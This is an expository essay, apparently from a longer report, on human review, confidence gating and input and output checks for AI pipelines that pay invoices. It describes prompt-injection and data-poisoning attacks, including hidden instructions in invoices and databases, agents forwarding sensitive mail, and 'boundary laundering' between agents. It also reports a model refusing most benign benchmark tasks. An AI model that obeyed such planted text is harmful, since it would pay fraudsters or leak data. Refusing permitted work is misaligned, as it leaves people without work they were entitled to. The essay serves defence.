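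Real systems have only estimates of these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If an invoice model approves payments too readily but rejects them accurately, it could be given a stricter threshold for approvals.

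### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally useful, but a reviewer may be good at one kind of case and poor at another. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, account for this difference. When all errors are equally serious, their ideal rule defers a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The expert may know something the model cannot, such as what a supplier said by phone that morning. If a case is hard for the model and even harder for the expert, deferring it makes an error more likely.

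Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and train the whole system together on past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training can then focus on the cases that the expert handles badly.

Mozannar and Sontag's mathematical guarantee, called consistency, is that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training arrives at the best possible division of work between model and expert. It assumes that the training cases are independent samples from the same source as future cases, and that the expert will go on behaving as before. They acknowledge that consistency may guarantee very little for a simple model or a small dataset.

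One experiment simulated a typical human annotator using real people's labels for small photographs. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time on average, but only 91.0% on cats. The jointly trained system deferred about half the images to the annotator and reached 96.3% accuracy, so it halved the annotator's work and was about one percentage point more accurate than the annotator alone. A rival system trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with an estimate of the annotator's. It deferred only a fifth of the images, but its accuracy was 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

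Another of their experiments shows that a good reviewer does not guarantee a good pipeline. The researchers measured how much more often a system for detecting offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.449 when the system divided the tweets between the model and the expert by comparing their confidence. An organisation that tests its model and its reviewers separately would miss this effect.

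### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on accurate probabilities. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the standard version, which works as follows for a company that will accept a 5% error rate:

1. The company collects 999 past cases with known answers and scores how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction in each.
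2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, it scores every possible answer and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

The resulting set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time. A pipeline can act if the set contains one answer and defer if it contains several or none.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this a strong assumption because it excludes many changes over time that occur in practice. A company that takes on 200 new suppliers or switches to different invoice-scanning software may violate this assumption.

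The 95% is also an average. If a company processes 900 invoices from regular suppliers and 100 from new ones, the sets could contain the correct answer for 99% of the regular invoices and only 59% of the new ones and still meet the target. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee 95% for each individual invoice is to include every possible answer, which makes the set useless.

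A 5% error rate over all cases also doesn't mean a 5% error rate among those that no one reviews. Suppose 500 of 1,000 invoices have a prediction set with a single answer, so the pipeline acts on them automatically. The 50 errors that the guarantee permits could all fall among those 500, which would make 10% of the automatic decisions wrong.

Newer methods address this problem. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a certificate that limits the error rate among only the automatic decisions. *CORA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate mobile phones, limiting the rate of harmful actions among those they execute. These guarantees also have conditions. For example, the certificate understates the error rate when the data include many runs of the same task.

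### How selection by confidence fails

These methods save little work unless the model's score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested eight such scores on a small open model with two billion parameters. The model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage of text, and got 81% right.

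The simplest score was the model's own stated confidence. The researchers found no threshold above which 95% of the answers were right, so they could not use this score to automate any answers. The model used only eight different confidence values, and gave similar ones to right and wrong answers. But the score did well on a common test of calibration, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, because most of its values were close to the overall accuracy. A weather forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every day would also do well on this test. A company that asks a supplier only whether the confidence scores are calibrated could therefore buy a score that is useless for choosing which cases to review.

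The best score came from a small classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal state. It could automate 62.1% of the answers at 95% accuracy. Reviewers also got a more useful queue, in which 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

Performance fell when the questions changed. On six datasets that the classifier had not seen in training, it could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even after the researchers chose a new threshold using those same answers. When they kept the threshold fixed, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. A company in that position would be unable to tell from the scores alone that its error rate had more than doubled.

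The researchers work for the company Egen AI and tested one small model on question answering. A larger model may judge its own answers better, so the exact percentages matter less than the drop on unfamiliar data.

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose which invoices to send. They can copy the style of invoices that the model accepts with high confidence, or hide an instruction telling the model to report high confidence. For this reason, AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify the risk of a request if the model has read the same untrusted content. Fixed rules should classify the risk, and a model's classification should be used only after a fixed rule has checked it.

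Fixed rules also have a weakness, because people who know them can evade them. A fraudster who learns that payments above $5,000 go to a reviewer can send ten invoices for $4,800 instead of one for $48,000. A better rule uses the total the company has paid into each bank account over the month. AWS likewise recommends combining the type of operation with signals such as request frequency and recent unusual activity.

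### Random audits and impact rules

A company that reviews only low-confidence outputs never finds out how often its high-confidence outputs are wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding random checks. Its simplest method sends an expert every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it.

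The threshold moves as the expert finds errors. Suppose the expert checks a random 5% of outputs above the threshold, and the company will let 10% of errors go unreviewed. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because about 19 similar errors have probably gone unseen. When the expert finds an error below the threshold, where every output is reviewed, the threshold falls slightly. In this example, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall.

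The method controls the share of errors that nobody reviews, and it needs no assumptions about the data or the quality of the scores. It therefore works even if the model is overconfident or the invoices change, although it may then send many more cases to the expert. In a test on screening harmful chatbot answers, all three methods Gibbs and his co-authors tried stayed close to their targets. On a second set of answers, which included tricks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three let through slightly more errors than their targets allowed.

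The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual and target shares is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η sets how far the threshold moves each time, γ is the random share and n is the expected number of errors. If η and γ are both 0.05, the gap is at most one percentage point after 4,000 errors. A company with one wrong invoice in 1,000 would have to process four million invoices to reach 4,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that works better when errors are rare by limiting unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions.

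They also assume that the expert is always right. If 10% of errors go unreviewed and the reviewer misses 40% of the rest, 46% of all errors get through. The company's audit records would not show this, since the reviewer's misses look like correct payments.

Random audits can also find small errors that selective review would skip. Suppose a model overpays a fifth of 100,000 invoices by $30 each. Under the review formula, a $30 error is worth reviewing only if its probability is above 50%, so nobody would look at these invoices, and the company would lose $600,000. A random sample of 100 would cost $800 to review and would contain about 20 of the errors. A reviewer who caught only 12 of them would still have good reason to look for a common cause.

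A random audit offers little protection for a single large payment. If a company checks 5% of high-confidence payments, a fraudulent $48,000 invoice in that group has a 95% chance of avoiding review. Organisations therefore add impact rules, which send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence. The company might require approval for every payment above $20,000 and for any change to a supplier's bank account.

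With an impact rule, a company doesn't have to estimate a very small probability. According to the table, reviewing a $48,000 payment is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.035%, or about one in 2,900. To be 95% sure the error rate is lower than that, the company would need about 8,600 similar payments in a row without an error. Few companies make that many payments of this size, and a fraudster can make the next one unlike the earlier ones.

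### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Some of the best evidence for selective review comes from medicine. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place in Sweden's public breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

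In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes.

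An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). Their reading workload fell by 44%, to little more than one reading per examination.

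Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed this comparison to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, not whether it was better. The expert panel's position paper still describes the extra detection as a real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

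MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can shift human attention towards risky cases without losing accuracy. It does not support removing people from the low-risk cases, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the decision support, which may have helped radiologists see cancers they would otherwise have missed.

In a later study of Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, so a second reader would not necessarily have found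 them.

Selective review also suits breast screening better than invoice payment. Fraudsters can design fake invoices to get a low risk score, whereas tumours do not adapt to the scoring. Many missed cancers are eventually discovered when patients fall ill between screenings, but a company may never find out that it paid a convincing fake invoice.

### Whose loss counts

The result of the review formula depends on whose loss is counted. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $3,000 claim and the patient does not appeal. The patient loses $3,000, which the insurer keeps. If the insurer enters its own loss, L is zero, and the formula never justifies a review, however likely an error is. If it enters the patient's loss, with the same review costs and a catch rate of 0.6, a review is worth its cost once the chance of error exceeds about 0.55%.

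Supporters of selective review can answer that the calculation should count everyone's losses, and that regulators could require this. Supporters of a legal right to a human decision would reply that a patient's access to a person should not depend on the insurer's estimate of how much the refusal matters. They could add that some harms, such as a delayed cancer treatment, have no agreed monetary value.

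The two views are compatible if the person affected can also ask for a review, as the British rules allow. The insurer would use its risk rules to choose most cases, and patients would add cases that its rules missed.

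## The case for checking every input

Risk scores, impact rules and human reviewers all depend on the data that reaches the pipeline. If a fraudster wrote the invoice, the amount the company compares with its $20,000 limit and the summary the reviewer reads may both come from the fraudster's text. Advocates of input checks therefore want software to examine every document, message and database record before a model reads it, as the Five Eyes guidance also recommends.

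Inputs need to be checked when they arrive because some evidence is available only then. When an email comes in, software can see which server sent it and whether its signature is valid. Once the model has combined the email with a purchase order and a supplier record, its answer may be a single number with no record of where it came from. The company also cannot count on the model to notice a problem, because the model may have learned from data with the same fault, and hostile text can change how it treats everything else it reads. The checks therefore have to run in separate software that the text cannot influence.

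Checks also have to cover internal sources, because outsiders wrote much of what a company's own databases contain. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a simulated database of job applicants. A group of agents that read the database then sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

### Five checks on one invoice

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance on the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. It lists ten practices, including tracking where data came from, signing it, encrypting it and controlling who can change it. Several apply to the $48,000 invoice from the packaging supplier.

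The company can start by checking the sender's identity and signature. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. A fraudster writing from a lookalike address cannot produce the supplier's signature. But the supplier may sign an invoice that bills the same delivery twice, and a criminal who has stolen the supplier's key can sign any document as the supplier.

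Provenance covers which mailbox received the invoice, which software extracted the text and who edited the result. NSA and its partners recommend a signed record that people can add to but not alter. Such a record would expose an employee who changed the account number between extraction and payment. It cannot show that the original invoice was truthful, and the agencies make the same point about "content credentials", a system for attaching a signed history to a media file.

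A format and range check then confirms that the date field contains a date, the account number has the right number of digits, and the amount falls within the supplier's usual range. This catches a misreading that turns $48,000 into $480,000 but not one that turns it into $43,000. A fraudster can pass the check by copying the layout of a real invoice.

The most useful check here is comparison with an independent source, such as the purchase order, the delivery receipt or the confirmed bank details. It can catch the $43,000 misreading, the duplicate bill and the fraudster's account. It fails if the purchase order is wrong too, or if an insider has changed both records.

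Finally, software can measure how far the invoice differs from the data used to build the model. The agencies call a lasting change of this kind data drift, and give the example of an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres. An invoice pipeline would have the same problem if a supplier started to state prices in cents. This check finds legitimate changes that the model may handle badly, but it misses a forgery that looks like an ordinary invoice.

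The agencies also say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This distinction offers little more than a reason to investigate, because an attacker can make changes slowly, and a company merger, which the agencies list as a cause of drift, can change the data abruptly.

An invoice can pass all five checks and still contain a line of text addressed to the model, because the checks cover only the sender, the history and the figures. The model processes all the text, including that line.

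### Data poisoning

An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is known as data poisoning. The model is then compromised before it receives its first invoice.

NSA and its partners describe two ways this can happen to large public datasets. The first involves datasets that are lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what users of the list download from it. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the case of COYO-700M. The second involves sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so a false edit made shortly beforehand can enter the copy before volunteers remove it. The agencies cite an analysis that estimated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this.

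The two attacks need different defences. The person who compiles the dataset can defend against the first by publishing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users then discard any file that does not match its hash. A hash does not help with the Wikipedia edit, because the false text was already there when the site made its copy. The agencies instead suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have looked at them. Data gathered straight from the web has no trusted original to compare with, and the agencies advise organisations not to use it if they cannot vet it properly.

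A company that buys a finished model can do little of this itself. The agencies suggest that it ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but this doesn't cover compromised material the developer failed to find. The company has more control over data it adds later. If the invoice model retrains every month on past approvals, each fraudulent invoice the company paid becomes an example of an invoice to pay. The agencies therefore want organisations to protect new data and user feedback as strictly as the original training data.

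### Prompt injection

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form that asks for something else, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers prevent this by having the software send its own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

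Language models have no equivalent separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a model receives a single sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The company's instruction to extract the amount and the supplier's text arrive in that same sequence, and nothing in the model's design makes one a command and the other data. David C thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

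Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to prioritise its instructions, marking untrusted text as data, or running a filter that detects hostile wording. But attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated such filters, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model tested.

Because no input filter catches everything, David C wants designers to rely less on keeping hostile text away from the model and to concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the company cannot make payments, so a model reading that email should not be able to make them either.

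Such limits make an agent less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The designs in that paper deliberately stop an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. An agent that cannot pay anyone after reading an email will not pay the fraudster, but it cannot pay the packaging supplier either.

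Input checking can meet this criticism by recording where text came from instead of trying to judge whether it is hostile. Software can treat the whole invoice as untrusted, let a model read it, and track every value the model extracts.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It extends Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out its parts. Suppose a clerk types, "Pay the new invoice from our packaging supplier if it matches the purchase order." The system then works as follows:

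1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request, but not the email or the invoice, and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the details, looks up the purchase order, compares the two and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns values in a fixed form, such as an amount and an order number.
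4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything that the program computes from the value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the call, the values in it and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

A hidden instruction to make a second payment cannot cause one, because the privileged model never receives the instruction. The quarantined model might follow it, but that model can only return a wrong value.

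A wrong value can still cause a loss. If the quarantined model returns the fraudster's account number, the program will carry out every step in the right order and pay the fraudster. The labels are there to prevent this. A policy can use them to block any payment to an account number that came from an email, so that the number has to come from the supplier's record.

Good policies are hard to write. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. Under this rule, the company could never pay an amount taken from an invoice. It could pay the amount on the purchase order and use the invoice only for comparison, but then a clerk would have to handle an honest invoice for a partial delivery.

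CaMeL also does not guarantee that the data is true. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that untrusted data can still decide which branch of the plan runs, an effect called branch steering. If the program pays matching invoices and sends the rest to a clerk, a forged invoice that matches the order gets paid. The company still needs to compare the invoice with a delivery receipt.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

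Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel settings. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure there than three lighter defences: restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. They describe the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

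The researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn companies against relying on a recent model and skipping the outside checks, because the benchmark may lack the stronger attacks that an adaptive opponent would use.

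The researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, after removing 29 that no system could complete as written. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This is partly because the privileged model has to write a program for data it has not seen. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance for CaMeL to perform reasonably. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only adjust the prompt or filter the text.

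Whether the security is worth the lost tasks depends on what each failure costs. Suppose CaMeL failed on an extra 134 of the company's 1,000 daily invoices, in line with the result for the strongest models, and a clerk handled each one for $8. The company would spend $1,072 a day, which it would recover if CaMeL prevented one $48,000 fraud every 45 days. The real failure rate might be lower, since invoices resemble one another more than the benchmark's tasks do.

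### CaMeL's successors

The attacks that still succeeded on MultiAgentDojo all exploited the same weakness. One agent handled untrusted data correctly but then copied it into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

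Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL on average, and 0.85 points fewer with the two strongest models. The researchers ran all these tests without policies on individual values, so the gains come only from protecting the plan.

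CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so it may not detect an unacceptable plan until the last step. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a map of every state the program could reach, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If the plan lacks that approval step, CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the privileged model, which can add the step before anything runs. An organisation could use the same method to confirm that every plan for a large payment includes a human review. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

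*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including its branches, before any model looks at the screen. A quarantined model then interprets the screenshots, and the run stops if a separate check detects an attack.

None of this fully proves that the original design is secure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which treats such systems mathematically, notes that CaMeL has no comparable theorem showing that its tracking is sound. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

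### NIST's control overlays

Companies that want an official checklist for their inputs will have to wait for NIST, which is preparing "overlays" for particular uses of AI. These select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. The project covers generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. In October 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

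The most detailed document so far is the January 2026 outline on predictive AI (NIST, 2026). It uses two examples, a model that predicts machine failures from sensor readings and one that screens CVs. The proposed controls include input validation, provenance, and restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project's page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the outline. The volume on agents is last in the planned order.

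The outline also suggests that software should search incoming data for system commands, much as it detects SQL injection. This makes sense for sensor readings, but it would be a poor model for the later volumes, because David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people about language models.

NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile may cover agents sooner. For a public working session in May 2026, NIST (2026) proposed that organisations treat all external content as untrusted, separate text according to whether it comes from developers, users or tools, and require strong checks before any tool call. An organisation that read "external" literally would leave out the database of job applicants. However, the proposal also applies zero trust to models and agents, which suggests checking internal sources too.

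### Unusual but legitimate inputs

Strict checks can also stop honest people whose cases are unusual. A one-person business might send the company its first invoice without a digital signature, in a foreign currency and from a new bank account. The invoice would fail the signature check, have no history behind it and look unlike the training data, just as a fraudster's invoice would. Strict formats can do similar harm in decisions about people, such as when a loan applicant's discharge letter does not fit any field on the form.

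Even fairly accurate checks stop more good invoices than bad ones, because most invoices are good. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily invoices are wrong, and the checks stop eight of them along with 3% of the good ones. The company then holds 38 invoices, 30 of them correct. If tightening the checks catches a ninth bad invoice but raises the share of good ones stopped to 10%, the company holds 108, more than the 96 its two reviewers can examine in a day.

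Labels have a similar problem, called label creep. Once an agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, everything it produces carries the label, and the system gradually blocks more harmless actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this on 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, with labels that could not be removed. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data and every message passed through a central agent, the share of calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher than under an ideal arrangement. Linking agents directly reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation used no language model and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it does not show how much work a real company would lose.

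Using a cautious model does not avoid the trade-off. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks, which would make the figure a poor guide to how often it refuses tasks in everyday use.

The best answer to the objection is that a failed check need not stop the task. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that offers ways to recover from a block. A person or a fixed rule can approve that exact action without affecting later ones. Trusted software can remove the sensitive part of the data. Or a temporary copy of the agent can read the untrusted document and return only an answer from a fixed list, although a hostile document might still make it choose the wrong answer. In the researchers' tests, utility, a measure of useful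 work completed, stayed between 64.2% and 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results depend on the policies the researchers chose, and the corresponding author works for a software vendor, Archestra.

Fraudsters can also exploit a recovery route. They can explain an unfamiliar account number by writing "We have changed banks", which is a common and often truthful explanation. The evidence for releasing a blocked invoice must therefore come from outside the invoice. A clerk who telephones the supplier should use the number already on file. If there is none, as with the one-person business, the clerk should get it from the colleague who placed the order.

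## The case for checking every output before it is carried out

Input checks cannot catch an error that the model itself makes. The packaging supplier's invoice may be genuine, signed and free of hidden instructions, and the model may still propose paying $84,000 instead of $48,000, or paying it twice because it has confused two order numbers. An output check compares the proposed payment with the company's records, so it can stop a wrong payment whether the model made a mistake or followed a fraudster's text.

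Checking every output works only if the model can propose actions but not carry them out. The model writes "pay supplier 2217 $48,000 for order 5530", and separate software, which the model cannot change or bypass, decides whether to send the money. Suppose that software pays only approved suppliers, only against open orders, and never more than $250,000 a day without a person's approval. It would reject every payment a hijacked model proposed to an unapproved recipient. The worst the model could do without a person's approval is cause approved suppliers to be paid for open orders at the wrong time or in the wrong amount, up to $250,000 a day.

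Confidence scores offer no such limit, because even conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average and only if new cases resemble old ones. The daily limit holds even if an attacker dictates every output, provided that the payment software is the only route to the bank and the model cannot edit the records that the rules rely on. An agent that can both update supplier accounts and propose payments could put a fraudster's account on file and then propose a payment to it that the rules would allow.

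### OWASP's two entries

The software-security body OWASP lists the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models, and two of the entries support this view. One of them, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before passing them to other software. One of its examples is a chat feature that turns requests into database commands. If a user asks it to delete every table and no software checks the resulting command, the database deletes them.

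Developers can prevent this the same way they prevent SQL injection, by keeping the query fixed and letting the model supply only a value, such as an order number. Separating commands from data in this way does not work on a language model's input, but it works on the output because the output goes to an ordinary database.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers the damage a model can do when developers give it too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without confirmation. In its example, a developer wants an assistant to summarise emails but installs an extension that can also send them. An attacker then sends an email that makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to them. The developer could have prevented this by using an extension that only reads mail, giving it read-only access to the mailbox, or requiring the user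 to press "send".

OWASP also recommends that the system behind each tool, not the model, decide whether an action may proceed, and that it check every request. OWASP classifies logging and rate limits as ways to reduce damage, because neither prevents the first harmful action. Google gives app developers similar advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*.

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications, drawing on thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third, up from sixth, and improper output handling tenth, down from fifth. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from a security training company, links the change to advice from the project's leaders to build systems in which "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing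 important breaks". Output checks are no less useful under the new ranking, because a company that has limited its agent to paying suppliers still has to check whether each payment is right.

### One payment, from proposal to confirmation

The $48,000 payment starts as a structured proposal, a short record with fixed fields for the supplier's number, the order number, the invoice number, the amount and the currency. It has no field for the bank account. The payment software looks that up in the supplier's record, so the model cannot get it wrong.

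The table shows one way to handle the rest. The time limits and amounts are illustrative.

| Step | What the software does | If the step fails | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Confirms that each field is present and valid, with no extra fields | Returns the proposal to the model once, then sends it to a clerk | Holds the payment |
| Business rules | Confirms that the supplier is on the approved list, the order is open and matches, and the amount is within the limit | Holds the payment and tells a clerk which rule it broke | Holds the payment until the records are available |
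| Human approval | Asks a reviewer about any payment above $20,000 | Cancels the proposal | Lets the request expire and alerts another reviewer |
| Authorisation | Decides whether this agent may make this payment now | Refuses and alerts security staff | Refuses, then asks for a new decision |
| Credential | Issues a pass for one payment, valid for two minutes | Sends nothing | Returns to authorisation |
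| Execution | Sends the payment with a unique reference | Records the bank's reason and holds the payment | Asks the bank what happened before sending anything again |
| Confirmation | Compares the bank's record with the proposal | Stops further payments to that account and asks the bank for the money back | Marks the payment as unresolved and alerts a clerk |

The model should not have unlimited attempts at the format check. If it can keep revising a rejected proposal, it may eventually find a version that passes, for example by splitting one large payment into three small ones. The software should count the attempts and keep the rejected versions, which may also help an investigator later.

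Authorisation comes after approval because the facts can change while a proposal waits. A reviewer might approve the payment at noon, and security staff might suspend the agent at one o'clock. An authorisation decision made just before execution takes the suspension into account. The credential then lasts only long enough to make the payment, so it no longer works if the agent's server leaks it an hour later.

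Failing closed is simple until the payment software contacts the bank. If the bank does not reply, the money may or may not have moved. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice, while treating the payment as failed could leave a completed transfer out of the accounts. The unique reference solves most of this problem, because the software can use it to check the payment's status with the bank, and a bank that supports such references will ignore a duplicate.

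The software should write a log entry both before and after it sends money, and it should send nothing if the log is unavailable. Otherwise, a crash halfway through could leave a payment without a record. A reversal needs the same checks as the original payment, because a hijacked agent that could cancel payments without checks could recall money from every honest supplier.

These steps make payments more likely to be delayed, because each payment depends on the supplier records, the order records, the decision point, the credential issuer, the log and the bank. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all six are available 99.4% of the time, and about six of the company's 1,000 daily invoices have to wait. A late payment usually does little harm, but the same delay could be dangerous in a system that controls a machine.

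### Why software must check the approval

An approval is a message in the pipeline, so zero trust applies to it too. If the payment software receives only the word "approved", it cannot confirm who approved what. An attacker could resend the approval from yesterday's payment, or an agent could get approval for one payment and send a different one.

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery and confirms her identity with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the shipping destination. The face scan is still valid, but she never agreed to the changed order.

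European payment law already deals with a version of this problem. A regulation supporting the EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, covers how banks confirm that a customer authorised a payment. According to Gervais in *What proof of human presence must mean*, Article 5 of that regulation sets three requirements for the online payments it covers. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either must make the code invalid.

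A bank can meet this requirement by computing the code from the amount, the payee and a secret key. Suppose a customer confirms a payment of €500 to her landlord, and malware on her computer then replaces the landlord's account with a criminal's. The bank recomputes the code for the criminal's account, gets a different result and refuses the payment.

The invoice company can bind its approvals in a similar way:

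1. Software writes the proposal in a fixed form, including the bank account from the supplier's record, and computes a hash of it.
2. The reviewer's device signs the hash together with the reviewer's identity, an expiry time and a number that the system accepts only once.
3. Just before execution, the payment software computes a hash of the payment it is about to send. It goes ahead only if the two hashes match, the signature is valid, the approval has not expired and the number is unused.

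This design gives an approval five properties:

- It names the reviewer, so the software can check that this person may approve a payment of this size.
- It covers the exact payment on the reviewer's screen, and no other payment from the same supplier or login session.
- It expires. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission for a narrow action is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon.
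- It works once, so an agent cannot use it for a second payment.
- It becomes void if the amount, the account or another important term changes.

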